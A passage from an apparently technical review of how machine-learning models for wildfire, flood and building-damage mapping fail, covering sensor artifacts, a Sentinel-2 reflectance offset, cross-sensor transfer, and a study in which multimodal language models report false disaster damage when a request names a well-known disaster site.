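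In the York guidance's design, the satellite would also send a compressed image with each alert for an expert to check, because the network can't tell a wildfire from a controlled burn or another source of intense heat. The article describes only a text alert with a place and time. The image would probably help with controlled burns and factories, but the safety case contains no test of how often an expert would correct the network or how long that would take.

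The simulated passes therefore do not show that the system would meet its false alarm requirement. The developers could test this directly by running the network on every suitable image of Oregon from one month, counting errors in the same units as FIRMS, and having people who had not seen the network's output decide which fires were real.

### The burned-area model and smoke

ACTIONS also produced a model that maps burned land after a fire, for commercial customers. The project team considered it less critical to safety and applied a lighter version of AMLAS. One team built both the training and verification data, but took them from different fires where it could and fixed the split before development began.

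The York guidance acknowledges that these data were biased towards clear skies. When the team later tried the model on more extreme scenes of active fire, the model falsely reported damage under thick smoke and cloud. The team suggested adding smoky images to the training data or running a separate smoke and cloud detector before the model.

The team had already listed the shortage of cloudy images as a limitation but had not fixed it. The shortage may matter little for a map made weeks after a fire, but emergency services often need a map while the fire is still burning, when smoke is most likely.

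### Newer data and tests in orbit

More recent projects rely less on labels generated by rules. *A Sentinel-2 benchmark dataset for deep-learning active-fire segmentation across 25 California wildfires* (Mitra, Narimani and Farajpoor, 2026) provides masks annotated by analysts for fires between July 2020 and August 2026. The imagery is useful for a detector like the one in ACTIONS, whose planned instrument shares bands with Sentinel-2. *Real-Time Wildfire Localization on the NASA Autonomous Modular Sensor using Deep Learning* (2026) also uses human annotations, for a detector that works with an airborne NASA sensor.

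Human labels would remove the circularity in the ACTIONS internal test, but people can also mistake a hot roof for a fire, especially from a single image. Testing a detector on 25 wildfires in one state would not show how it behaves over Tokyo. Testing for false alarms requires many images of places with no fire, including cities, factories and bare ground.

A test in orbit would provide evidence that archived Landsat images cannot, because the satellites would carry a different instrument. Hawkins and colleagues give its sharpest resolution as 10 metres, compared with 30 metres for the training images. Their figures also suggest a possible gap in coverage. The satellite moves 7.14 kilometres a second over the ground and the network processes one frame every five seconds, so successive frames are 35.7 kilometres apart, but each covers at most 32.5 kilometres. Unless the real design differs,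 the network would never process images of some of the ground along the satellite's path, and the image tests would not count fires there as misses.

In the safety case, Hawkins and colleagues left such checks for later, when they planned to compare alerts from orbit with other fire data on the ground and update the software where necessary. The York guidance recommends simulating sensor faults before launch, while the network is still easy to change, and suggests that developers may be able to send revised weights to the satellite once they have real flight data.

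## Which artifacts and sensor changes have broken these models?

Researchers have found models mapping hill shadows as water, grading buildings under cloud as undamaged and matching images by their blank corners. The largest measured losses in accuracy come from changes of sensor. In *Semantic segmentation of water bodies in very high-resolution satellite and aerial images*, Wieland, Martinis and colleagues found that six networks trained on one satellite's images lost an average of 0.31 IoU on images from other satellites. Researchers found most other faults by looking at a map or plotting the pixel values, and often nobody measured how much these faults reduced accuracy.

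### Blank strips and tile edges

Satellites scan the ground in long strips called swaths. An image file usually covers a rectangle, so its pixels beyond the edge of the swath hold no measurement. When software cuts the file into tiles, some tiles consist almost entirely of these empty pixels.

Paul and Ganju (2021), in *Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery with Semi-Supervised Learning*, found radar tiles in the ETCI flood data that contained less than 0.5% of an image, and excluded them from training. Ghosh, Garg and Motagh, in *Automatic Flood Detection from Sentinel-1 Data Using Deep Learning Architectures*, trace noisy tiles in the same data to a mismatch between the edges of the Sentinel-1 files and the window used to cut them into tiles. They report 66,810 tiles before filtering and 33,405 after. This is exactly half, and each location has two tiles, one per radar channel, so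 the drop may come from counting pairs rather than removing faulty tiles. Neither team measured how much the blank tiles would have harmed a network.

A test can also leave out blank tiles without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Daou scored only tiles with at least 600 flooded pixels. An ETCI tile has 65,536 pixels, so one with image data in only 0.5% of them has about 328 usable pixels and would be excluded unless its label marked floodwater in the blank part. Blank tiles therefore don't affect their score, but the score doesn't measure whether the network reports floods in them.

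Images from NASA's MODIS sensors have gaps near the equator, where neighbouring swaths, each 2,330 kilometres wide, do not meet. *Reducing Effects of Swath Gaps on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a learned model was used to search for images similar to a given one, such as a picture of a hurricane, it returned images with a gap in the same place.

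To reproduce the fault, they took 35 images from seven classes, such as beach and forest, and made five versions of each. One version was intact, and each of the other four had a blank square in a different corner, covering 20% of the image. Searches with a ResNet50 network returned images with the square in the same corner, even when they belonged to the wrong class. Activation maps, which show where in an image a network responds most strongly, also highlighted the square.

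Chen and colleagues filled the gap with pixels sampled from the rest of the image, and report that the network then performed about as well as one that used intact images. The experiment was small and included no disaster images, so it does not show how much a gap would distort a flood or fire map. Filling gaps in a finished map would be a bad idea, because responders need to know where the satellite did not see the ground.

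Another option is to train with artificial gaps. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which presents a general-purpose mapping model, describes blanking out a thin line at a random angle across the Sentinel-1 images in a training sequence. The line is half a pixel to two pixels wide, so this prepares a model for narrow seams but not for a tile that is 99% empty.

Landsat 7's Scan Line Corrector failed mid-mission in 2003, and later images have wedge-shaped gaps over about 22% of each scene, according to Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*. A network trained only on the earlier images would never have seen these gaps.

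Networks can create false edges at tile borders, where they have less surrounding ground to go by and their output may not match that of the next tile. *Off to new Shores* (2024) reports serious artifacts of this kind from learned flood models that had performed well in tests. Running the models on tiles that overlapped by half and averaging the results at each pixel removed the artifacts entirely. The clean-up also deleted every remaining patch smaller than 50 pixels, which removes speckle but could remove a small flood.

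### Cloud over buildings

Cloud causes two kinds of error in damage maps. In *Automated Building Segmentation and Damage Assessment from Satellite Images for Disaster Relief*, Yuan, Azimi and colleagues ran networks trained on xBD on two places outside that dataset: Beira, Mozambique, after Cyclone Idai in 2019, and Beirut after the 2020 port explosion. When cloud covered a building in the image from before the disaster, the network missed the building and left it out of the damage assessment. When cloud covered a building only in the later image, the network commonly graded it as undamaged. The second error is worse for responders because the map shows a building as undamaged when the satellite could not see it after the disaster.

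Yuan and colleagues reduced the first error by combining building detections from two earlier images taken on different dates. In Praia Nova, a district of Beira, the IoU for buildings was 38.9% with one image, 49.9% with the other and 53.2% with both. Combining earlier images doesn't help when cloud covers buildings after the disaster. The simplest remedy in that case is a cloud mask that changes the grade to "unknown", as Microsoft's platform did in Venezuela.

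Cloud can also introduce errors into the reference data. *Amazon's 2023 Drought* (2024) describes a network trained on masks made from optical images to map water in Sentinel-1 radar images. In some of the network's apparent errors, its map was right and the mask was wrong because of cloud.

Many tests exclude cloud. Wieland and colleagues used training images with at most 5% cloud, and they masked cloud and cloud shadow by hand in the independent test images before scoring. This makes sense for comparing networks, but the scores apply only to cloud-free areas. A response team would have to mask cloud and shadow the same way, by hand or with another model, before it could expect the same accuracy.

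### Images that do not line up

A damage model compares two images of the same building, usually taken from different angles. Tall buildings appear to lean in different directions, and one image may be shifted by several pixels relative to the other. A building outline that is correct in one image then only partly overlaps the building in the other.

Misalignment affects small buildings most. If an outline 10 metres square is shifted 2 metres along each axis, the overlap is 8 × 8 = 64 square metres and the combined area is 100 + 100 − 64 = 136, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 64 / 136 = 0.47. For a house 5 metres square, the same shift gives 9 / 41 = 0.22. Yuan and colleagues note that the average house is much smaller in Beira than in xBD, so the same misalignment would do more harm there.

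The xBD labels contain this error too. According to *On the Generalization Ability of a Global Model for Rapid Building Mapping* (2021), the dataset's makers used map coordinates to copy building outlines from the earlier image to the later one, and differences in date and viewing angle left some outlines out of place. A network can therefore lose points for correctly marking where a building appears in the later image.

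The winning xView2 network dealt with misalignment inside the model. It processed the two images in separate branches before comparing them, and its developers widened the building masks slightly to allow for small shifts. Yuan and colleagues instead aligned the images first with AROSICS, an open-source program. It compares small windows at regular points across two images to estimate the shift at each point, discards unreliable estimates and warps one image to fit the other. They also used AROSICS to align their reference data, which came from drone images, with the satellite images. The paper's pictures show clearly better alignment, but it does not separately report the effect on damage grades.

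### Shadows, sand and rough water

Radar flood maps rely on water looking dark, but other things also look dark, including the ground behind a steep hill, which the slanted radar pulse cannot reach. The network in *Amazon's 2023 Drought* mapped all mountain-shaded areas as water, despite an F1 score of 0.930 on both its training and validation images and very few false alarms. Such areas were presumably rare in the validation images, so the error did not noticeably lower the score.

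More training on the same kind of image might not help much, because the paper describes the shaded areas as having exactly the same pattern as water. It recommends a separate mask. Sialelli and colleagues explain that anyone with an elevation model and the satellite's viewing geometry can calculate where radar shadow will fall before downloading an image. Some radar products include a shadow mask, such as the OPERA product that *Deep Self-Supervised Disturbance Mapping* (2025) uses.

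The opposite error occurs when wind roughens the water. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the Addicks and Barker reservoirs near Houston were full, and their rough surfaces returned a strong radar signal. *ALTIS* reports that its fixed brightness rule misclassified this water as dry land. Because the mapped edge of the flood lay inside the real one, the system also underestimated the depth. The paper suggests using a wider permanent-water mask around reservoirs and taking depths from water gauges instead of radar.

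Elevation data can also cause errors in depth estimates. The elevation model in *ALTIS* included highway overpasses and bridge decks as ground. Subtracting a bridge deck's height from the water's height makes the flood look shallower than it is on the street below.

Dry sand, wet snow and bare fields are harder to rule out by geometry. Paul and Ganju point out that recently harvested fields reflect little in either radar channel and can resemble floodwater, and that the ETCI test images came mainly from a farming region along the Red River in North America. The problem grows when a model runs for years. Suppose it wrongly marks a dry pixel as flooded in 0.1% of images. Over ten years of images taken every 12 days, about 300 in all, the chance of at least one false alarm is

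1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%,

if the errors are independent. Real look-alikes recur in the same places, so the errors would cluster in deserts and farmland instead of spreading evenly.

Misra, White and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Mapping Global Floods with 10 Years of Satellite Radar Data*, which used a learned model to compare radar images from before and during a flood. They used data on soil moisture, temperature, terrain and land cover to account for false alarms, and excluded cities, dry regions and rough terrain from the map because results there were unreliable. The model detected 35% of the area that an optical record had marked as flood-prone. Leaving the excluded regions out of the comparison raised the figure to 48%, an effect the Copernicus exclusion mask also has.

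Fire detectors use outside checks too, such as the MODIS test for sun glint and the Landsat check of earlier images for gas flares and factories. The ACTIONS network had no earlier images to use.

### What adding 1,000 did to Sentinel-2 data

Sentinel-2 files store reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects, as whole numbers. Users used to divide the stored number by 10,000. On 25 January 2022 ESA switched to a new processing version, Baseline 04.00, which adds an offset to the stored values at both of the standard processing levels, according to the Norwegian data hub satellittdata.no. The offset allows the files to hold slightly negative reflectances. With an offset of 1,000, the correct conversion became

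reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000.

Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned users of a "high risk" that the changes would affect their processing. Software that still used the old formula would make every pixel 0.1 too bright.

For a normalised ratio of two bands with stored values *a* and *b*, the offset cancels in the difference but not in the sum:

(a − b) / (a + b) becomes (a − b) / (a + b + 2,000).

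The index therefore shrinks towards zero, especially for dark surfaces. For a water pixel with a green value of 600 and a shortwave-infrared value of 100, it falls to about a quarter of its correct value. The table gives worked examples with plausible reflectances.

| Pixel | Test | Correct | Offset left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water: green 600, shortwave infrared 100 | MNDWI | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Crop: near infrared 3,000, red 500 | Vegetation index (NDVI) | 0.71 | 0.45 |
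| Conifer forest: near infrared 1,800, shortwave infrared 400 | Burn ratio | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Water: near infrared 400 | Water if reflectance is below 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Fire: shortwave infrared 6,200, near infrared 2,000 | Fire if the ratio is above 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The harm depends on the rule used to classify water. A map that counts every pixel with a positive MNDWI as water would still classify the first pixel correctly, because the sign doesn't change. A map that requires an index above 0.3 would miss it, and the fixed near-infrared threshold in the fourth row would also miss the water.

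The fire in the last row has the same reflectances as the burning pixel that passed the Schroeder conditions earlier. Those conditions are for Landsat-8, and a developer who applied them to Sentinel-2 but forgot the offset would miss this fire, because its band ratio would drop below 2.5. The same mistake would make the separate condition that shortwave-infrared reflectance exceed 0.5 too easy to meet.

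Burn maps that compare images from two dates are especially vulnerable to this change. The burn ratio is near infrared minus shortwave infrared, divided by their sum, and a large drop after a fire suggests burned land. If the first image was taken before the change and the second after it, the ratio for the unburned conifer forest in the table appears to drop by 0.30. *Real-Time Wildfire Localization on the NASA Autonomous Modular Sensor using Deep Learning* mentions an earlier study that labelled Landsat pixels as fire when the drop exceeded 0.27, a threshold that would count this healthy forest as burned.

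Correcting the data twice is even worse. Sialelli and colleagues warn that some platforms subtract the offset before users download the images. If a user then subtracts 1,000 again, the water pixel has values of −400 and −900, and its MNDWI is 500 / −1,300 = −0.38, so even the rule that counts positive values as water misses it. Users have to check the processing version recorded in the file rather than rely on the image's date, because ESA later reprocessed the whole archive and a 2019 image may carry the offset. The software produces no error message if they apply the wrong correction.

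In *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, a thread on the Sentinel Hub user forum, a user traced unexpectedly low NDVI values to the missing offset correction. *EO-VAE* (2026), which uses the large TerraMesh dataset to train a model that compresses satellite images, shows that the offset was not consistently removed from the dataset's later images, although the documentation stated that it had been. A plot of the lowest pixel value in each image has a sharp step at the date of the change, with many later values near −1,000. Neither source reports a measured loss in performance for a flood or fire model.

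Developers commonly rescale a neural network's inputs using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. If reflectance in one band has a standard deviation of 0.05, a forgotten offset of 1,000 (0.1 in reflectance) shifts every pixel by two standard deviations. Rescaling each image by its own darkest and brightest values would cancel the offset, because both values include it. But the network would then lose the absolute brightness of the ground, which can help it tell water from other dark surfaces.

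### Lost satellites and different processing

Sentinel-1 had two radar satellites until a power failure ended the Sentinel-1B mission in December 2021. The time between passes then rose from about 6 days to 12 until Sentinel-1C began operating in December 2024, according to *Geographical Context Matters* (2025). Flood services received fewer images, though no algorithm became less accurate on the images it received. If a flood lasts three days and its timing is unrelated to the satellite's, the chance that a satellite passes over during it is 3/6 = 50% with both satellites and 3/12 = 25% with one. A test on archived images would not show this loss because it includes only floods that a satellite imaged.

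Using whatever other radar images are available can introduce a new error. Sentinel-1 passes over some places heading north and others heading south, and it views a slope from opposite sides depending on its direction. Sialelli and colleagues warn against treating images from the two directions as interchangeable without a correction. A model that compares images from before and after a flood could mistake the change in viewing direction for a change on the ground.

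Different processing of the same radar signal also matters. Google Earth Engine, Microsoft's Planetary Computer and the Copernicus archive supply Sentinel-1 data with different elevation models, noise treatment and conventions for brightness. Two of the conventions, called sigma nought and gamma nought, are related on flat ground by

γ⁰ = σ⁰ / cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. At 40 degrees, gamma nought is 1.31 times as large, or about 1.2 decibels higher. A water threshold tuned on one would be in the wrong place for the other, and a network would see slightly brighter ground everywhere.

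Developers often download training data from one platform for convenience, then run the finished model on another with more computing power. Sialelli and colleagues warn that any difference in processing between the two can make the model fail silently by producing a wrong map that looks plausible. The held-out test can't detect this because the test images were processed the same way as the training images. The researchers recommend choosing the platform for the final map before collecting training data, and checking the finished map against independent reference data.

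### A water model on other sensors

In the most informative cross-sensor test, Wieland and colleagues trained networks on IKONOS satellite images taken between 2000 and 2009 and sharpened to 0.8 metres per pixel. They tested the networks on held-out IKONOS images and on GeoEye-1, WorldView-2 and WorldView-3 images of three sites in France, India and Germany, taken in normal conditions and during floods.

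The best network at first used only red, green and blue light. On other sensors, its IoU for normal water fell from 0.74 to 0.45. Recall hardly changed (0.82 and 0.85), but precision fell from 0.85 to 0.47, so more than half of what it labelled as water was not water. The table shows how the score changed as the researchers added remedies one by one.

| Version of the network | IKONOS | Other sensors, normal water | Other sensors, flood |
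|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Near infrared added | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Slope of the ground added | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Random changes to training images | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Starting weights learned from ordinary photographs | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Contrast stretched in every band | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Near-infrared light made by far the largest difference. Water absorbs it strongly, so the band gives the network a physical signal that varies less between sensors than colour does. Augmentation, which randomly changed the contrast, brightness, scale and rotation of the training images, added only 0.01 to 0.02. The contrast stretch, which rescales each band between its 2nd and 98th percentiles, made no difference on IKONOS, so a developer who tested only on that original sensor would have had no reason to use it. On normal water from other sensors,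 it raised recall from 0.74 to 0.86 but lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.82.

Starting from a network trained on Sentinel-2 images made transfer to other sensors worse than starting from random weights. IoU on those sensors was 0.63 compared with 0.66 for normal water, and 0.76 compared with 0.82 for floods.

A network trained on satellite images failed almost completely on aerial images. The aerial images had no near-infrared band, so the network used colour and slope. It scored 0.63 on normal water in images from other satellites but 0.10 on normal water in aerial images, where only 12% of what it labelled as water was water. Training on a mixture of IKONOS images and lower-quality images from an online map service, with the contrast stretch, raised the aerial score to 0.78. It also raised the score for floods in satellite images from 0.67 to 0.82.

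These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the sensor alone, because the new images also showed new places. The three satellite sites cover only 99 square kilometres, and the three aerial sites cover about three. The researchers also chose the best network partly by its scores on these test images before trying further remedies, so the final scores are probably somewhat optimistic for a fourth site. The gain from near-infrared light is so large that neither problem is likely to explain it.

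### A fire model moved from satellite to aircraft

Pereira and colleagues trained a fire-detection network on Landsat-8 images. When NASA's airborne wildfire study ran it on images from an aircraft, the network found 74.8% of fire pixels, with a precision of 53.2%. A new network trained on human-labelled airborne images found 84.0%, with a precision of 58.6%.

The published IoU values, 47.5% for the Landsat network and 74.0% for the new one, suggest a much larger gap, but they do not seem to measure the same thing. Precision *P* and recall *R* determine the IoU for a single class:

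IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1).

This gives a fire IoU of about 45% for the Landsat network and 53% for the new one. The published 74% matches the average of the new network's fire IoU and its background IoU, which is close to 96%. A version of the network that found only 1.1% of fire pixels still has a published IoU of 47.8%, which supports this reading. The difference in fire IoU is therefore probably about 8 percentage points, not 26.

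Part of that difference comes from the new network's extra bands. It used 12, including thermal ones, while the Landsat network used three. When the NASA team trained a version on the same three bands, recall was 76.8%, only two points above the Landsat network, and precision was 64.0%. The remaining gap could come from the change of instrument or from the labels, because threshold rules labelled the Landsat images and people labelled the airborne ones. The test set had 85 image patches from two flights, so a small gap in recall is weak evidence of a real difference.

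### Building models after a disaster

*On the Generalization Ability of a Global Model* tested a building-mapping network, trained on aerial images of more than 100 cities, on satellite images taken after 14 of the xBD disasters. Building IoU ranged from 0.556 for the 2013 tornado in Moore, Oklahoma, to 0.107 for Hurricane Harvey. Precision was fairly high but recall was low, so the network missed many buildings that were still standing.

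The move from aerial to satellite images does not fully explain this, because the network did very well on satellite images from before the disasters. The paper suggests that conditions after a disaster blur the edges of buildings. Its proposed method maps buildings before and after a disaster and treats those that disappear as damaged, so every intact building that the network missed in the second image would become a false alarm. The paper reports significant improvements from all three remedies it tests: further training on a few labelled samples from each disaster, a network that changes the style of the new images to resemble the old ones, and domain adversarial training, which pushes a network to learn features that look alike in both sets of images.

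Changing the resolution of the training images can improve a model's results in one city and worsen them in another. Yuan and colleagues expected that halving the resolution of the xBD images, from about 45 to 90 centimetres per pixel, would make their buildings resemble the small houses of Beira. They trained one network on the original images, one on the coarser images and one on both. The table gives the IoU for destroyed buildings.

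| Training images | Beirut | Praia Nova, Beira | Macurungo Hospital area, Beira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Coarser | 50.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Both | 56.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Mixed-resolution training raised the score in Beirut, for which it was not designed, by 13.6 points, though this gain is uncertain because the test there has only 40 destroyed buildings. In Beira, it reduced already poor results to near zero. A response team that had tested the method only on Beirut would still have had good reason to adopt it, and would then have missed almost every destroyed building in Beira. Further training on labelled buildings from another part of Beira did little for destroyed buildings in either Beira test area, and it cut the score in Beirut to 27.8%.

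## Why do multimodal language models report damage that an image does not show?

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, sometimes report damage because a request names a place where a well-known disaster once happened. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, gave 27 of these models the same images and question, changing only one sentence that named a place. The false alarm rate on images of intact buildings was 7.4% with no place name, 12.6% with the true place name, and 21.6% when the sentence also gave the month of the disaster there. Checking the image files for artifacts would not find this fault, because it comes from the wording of the request.

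### How these models differ from a damage classifier

A trained damage classifier assigns an image one of a fixed set of grades, whereas a multimodal language model responds in words to an image and a written request. Its training text includes much about past disasters. Responders can question it without collecting labels or training anything, and can later ask something different. Chen and colleagues note that responders routinely say where an image was taken so that the model can account for local building styles and terrain.

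There is little evidence that multimodal language models are in operational use. Chen and colleagues cite systems in development that estimate earthquake impacts from street-level photographs, coordinate damage assessment and alerts, or track rebuilding, but they name no emergency service that already relies on one. The maps that HOTOSM and Microsoft made after the Venezuelan earthquakes came from trained damage models.

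### How well they count damage

*Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* compares two recent multimodal language models with SIREN, which uses trained networks to find buildings and roads and ordinary code to count them. The language models received a before-and-after pair of images, one query and definitions of the terms. The table gives the average counting error per image pair for four of the eight queries.

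| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments | Large destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.90 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.74 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.97 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Always answering zero | 9.31 | 3.27 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

On four of the eight queries, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than a program that always answers zero. A count is further from the truth than zero only if it is more than double the true number, so the model must have overcounted badly on some images. SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other images from the same 15 disasters. It was also much faster, taking 0.64 seconds to answer all eight queries on one image pair, while Claude took 36 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol took 98.

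Older models did even worse. *DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on images from 36 disasters. One of them, InternVL3-8B, chose the right type of disaster 53.5% of the time but the right number of damaged buildings only 30.3% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Further training on disaster images raised accuracy on such questions by up to 10.4 points. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were better at recognising visible damage than at counting buildings or identifying their use. The models' scores for written damage reports are harder to interpret, because another language model wrote the reference reports from summaries of the labels.

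In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that disaster work requires more than answering questions about images. Their benchmark has 2,921 tasks in which software agents call mapping tools, for example to find a route around a flood.

### Changing only the place name

A benchmark score measures how often a model is right but not what its answers depend on. Chen and colleagues tested what the answers depend on for 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 13 proprietary ones. They collected 240 pairs of optical images from 43 disasters in 22 countries. In each pair, every building in the earlier image was intact, and the later image of the same area showed damage.

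The standard question was whether the image showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster. It appeared either alone or after a sentence such as "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon." The added sentence never mentioned a disaster. It named the true place, the site of another well-known disaster, or a control place with no well-known disaster, such as Marseille.

| Sentence before the question | False alarms, all models | Open-weight | Proprietary | Damage detected, all models |
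|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 10.0% | 4.6% | 68.5% |
| True place | 12.6% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 72.7% |
| True place and month of the disaster | 21.6% | 23.5% | 19.5% | about 77% |
| Site of another disaster | 8.7% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 65.4% |
| Control place | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 54.5% |

Giving the models the true place name raised their false alarm rate by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.5) but did not help them tell damaged areas from intact ones. The gap between their detection and false alarm rates was 61.1 points without the name and 60.1 with it, so the name mostly made the models more likely to answer "yes" for every image.

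Suppose a responder submits 1,000 images, 100 of which show damage. Without a place name, the average model flags about 69 of the damaged images and 67 of the 900 intact ones, so 51% of its flags are correct (its precision). Given the true place and month, it flags 77 damaged images and 194 intact ones, and precision falls to 28%. Given a control place, precision rises to 71%, but the model flags only 55 of the damaged images.

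The effect of the true name varied by disaster, from a drop of 2.9 points to a rise of 28.6 points for southwestern Haiti, which had an earthquake in 2021. False alarms rose in 24 of the 27 models.

Chen and colleagues warn that models may under-report damage when a new disaster strikes a place with no famous disaster in its past. This is plausible, but the control sentences don't test it directly. They gave the wrong location, so part of the drop in detection could come from a mismatch between the place named and the scene.

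### Image pairs, dates and rescue teams

Giving the models an image from before the disaster made the error worse, even though comparing images from before and after is standard practice in damage mapping. On 137 images of areas that a disaster had left intact, the place name raised false alarms by 5.6 points when the models received only the later image, and by 16.9 points when they also received the earlier image of the same area. With both images, false alarms rose in all 27 models.

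One possible reason is that being given two images may make a model more likely to report a change. In *Beyond Before-and-After Images*, Garg, Arora and Ghosh (2026) tested one small model, InternVL3-2B, on 9,031 questions about image pairs from 41 disasters. Its accuracy was only 0.5 points higher with the true earlier image than with a second copy of the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. On yes-or-no questions about change, where half the correct answers were "changed", the model answered "changed" for 38% of single images and for 65% to 78% of pairs, whether or not the first image was the true earlier one.

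If larger models have the same tendency, a pair of images may bring them closer to reporting damage, and adding a place name may then lead more of them to report it. Nobody has tested this. The second image can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues measured the 16.9-point difference against the same image pairs without a place name.

Adding the month of the disaster also strengthened the effect. That date was wrong for images taken before the disaster, so the 21.6% figure is somewhat artificial. But the date also increased false alarms on images taken afterwards, where it was roughly right. The country, the coordinates or the date alone each added less than 2 points. Coordinates are therefore a safer way to give a location than a name, at least for these models.

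Chen and colleagues then asked the models to make simulated response decisions for sites in 21 disasters. For a single intact site, the models chose to send a team 7.8 points more often when the request gave the disaster's place name instead of a matched control place. In another task, the models had to send the only rescue team to one of two sites, one intact and one damaged. They chose the intact site 10.6 points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had the control name. No human analyst reviewed these choices, although one probably would in a real response.

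### Evidence that the models recall past disasters

A place name can lead a model to report damage that an image does not show. Several results suggest that this happens because the model associates the name with a particular disaster, rather than with poverty or danger in general.

When the request gave the place and month, the models reported damage in 9.2% of answers about a plain grey image, compared with 0.8% when it did not. A grey image has no buildings to misread, so the expectation of damage alone was enough to produce a false alarm.

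Chen and colleagues kept the place name and moved the date up to 24 months earlier or later. False alarms were 10.2 points higher for dates after the disaster than for matching dates before it. Some models could correctly classify, from text alone, whether the disaster had happened by a given date. These models gave no extra false alarms for dates they placed before the disaster, but their false alarms jumped in the month it happened and then declined over the next two years.

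False alarms tended to rise more for disasters that the models knew more about. The researchers used text-only tests to score how much each of ten open-weight models had learned about each disaster. The rank correlation between this score and the rise in false alarms was 0.55, compared with 0.26 between the death toll and that rise.

The most direct test used four disasters from 2025 and 2026, including the Venezuelan earthquakes. Each model saw only the disasters that it did not recognise in text. In open-weight models, adding the true place and date did not raise the false alarm rate (5.9% without them, 3.6% with them), but adding the place and date of a well-known disaster to the same images raised it to 23.7%. The pattern was weaker in proprietary models, whose rates were 1.4% without a place and date, 3.5% with the true ones and 7.3% with those of a well-known disaster. The test had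 only 19 image pairs.

The effect was also larger in bigger models, and larger in languages with big Wikipedia editions (10.6 points) than in those with small ones (2.1 points). A model that handles Hausa or Amharic poorly may fail to connect the place name with anything, which could also explain the language result. Changing what a model had learned about a disaster and then repeating the test would be stronger evidence of cause, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

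### Leaving the name out

Omitting the place name removes the most obvious trigger, but a model may still infer a location from the image. Chen and colleagues used 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage, and asked the models where each image was taken and, separately, whether it showed damage. For images from countries without a recent major war, open-weight models reported damage 19.3% of the time when they placed the scene in a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they did not. When they guessed the wrong country, they often chose Ukraine, even for scenes in Canada.

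This is only an association, and something in the image could produce both answers. Dry landscapes were linked to false alarms even more strongly than the inferred country was. A separate experiment that varied the country named in the request is more convincing. Open-weight models reported damage in 12.8% of answers when the request named no country, 3.3% when it named a country without recent major conflict, and 15.0% when it named a different conflict-affected country.

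### Safeguards and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tested common remedies on requests that gave the place and month. Without a remedy, these details raised the false alarm rate by 14.5 points. The table shows how much of that rise remained when the remedies were used.

| Safeguard | Remaining rise in false alarms (points) | Change in damage detected (points) | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
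| Instruction to use only visible evidence | 3.3 | −21.3 | 100% |
| Option to answer "unsure" | 3.8 | −20.0 | 96.6% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 6.3 | −14.6 | 99.7% |
| Model lists visible damage first | 9.5 | −4.8 | 99.5% |
| Withhold damage reports with stated confidence below 95 | 4.0 | −20.8 | 73.8% |
| Majority vote of the 27 models | 12.3 | +3.7 | 100% |
| Withhold answers that change when the name is added | 0 | +2.2 | 83.5% |
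| Supply a damage detector's estimate (SKAI) | 8.2 | −3.6 | 100% |
| Supply the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 | +3.8 | 100% |

The instruction to use only visible evidence worked mainly by making the models report less damage of any kind. Confidence scores were a poor filter because the median score was 85 out of 100 for false alarms caused by the name and 90 for correct detections. Voting helped little because different models made the same mistakes.

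Surprisingly, the last row shows that the place name still added 6.6 points for intact scenes, even though the request stated that 0% of the buildings were damaged. But half of these requests included a warning that tools producing such estimates can be unreliable and an instruction to use "what you know about this location", which encourages the error being tested. When the instruction was to weigh the image and the estimate together, the place name added 4.2 points.

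Withholding answers that change when the name is included looks like the most usable option. It requires two queries per image and leaves 16.5% of cases unanswered. A service could pass those cases to an analyst. It does not catch false alarms that the model gives both with and without the name.

Further training on satellite images did not reliably fix the problem. GeoChat, which was adapted this way, had a 44-point gap in false alarms between disaster sites and control places, about six times the gap of the model it was built from. Another adapted model, TEOChat, narrowed the gap by 10.6 points but detected 30 points less real damage.

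### Why an ordinary test set would miss this

A held-out test cannot reveal the effect if it gives the model images without place names. Without them, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Max both had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. When the models were given the true place and month, the rate was 1.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 25.5% for Qwen3.8-Max. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought both models were equally unlikely to raise false alarms.

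Adding names to a test set is not enough if all the images show damage, because the names raise the detection rate and would make the model look better. The test also needs images of intact scenes from places with famous disasters.

An event-based split exposes many weaknesses in trained classifiers, but it does not solve this problem either, because articles about a disaster may remain in the model's training text even when the developer has excluded images of it. Testing only on disasters that happened after training avoids this leak but also hides the effect, since the training text contains nothing about those disasters.

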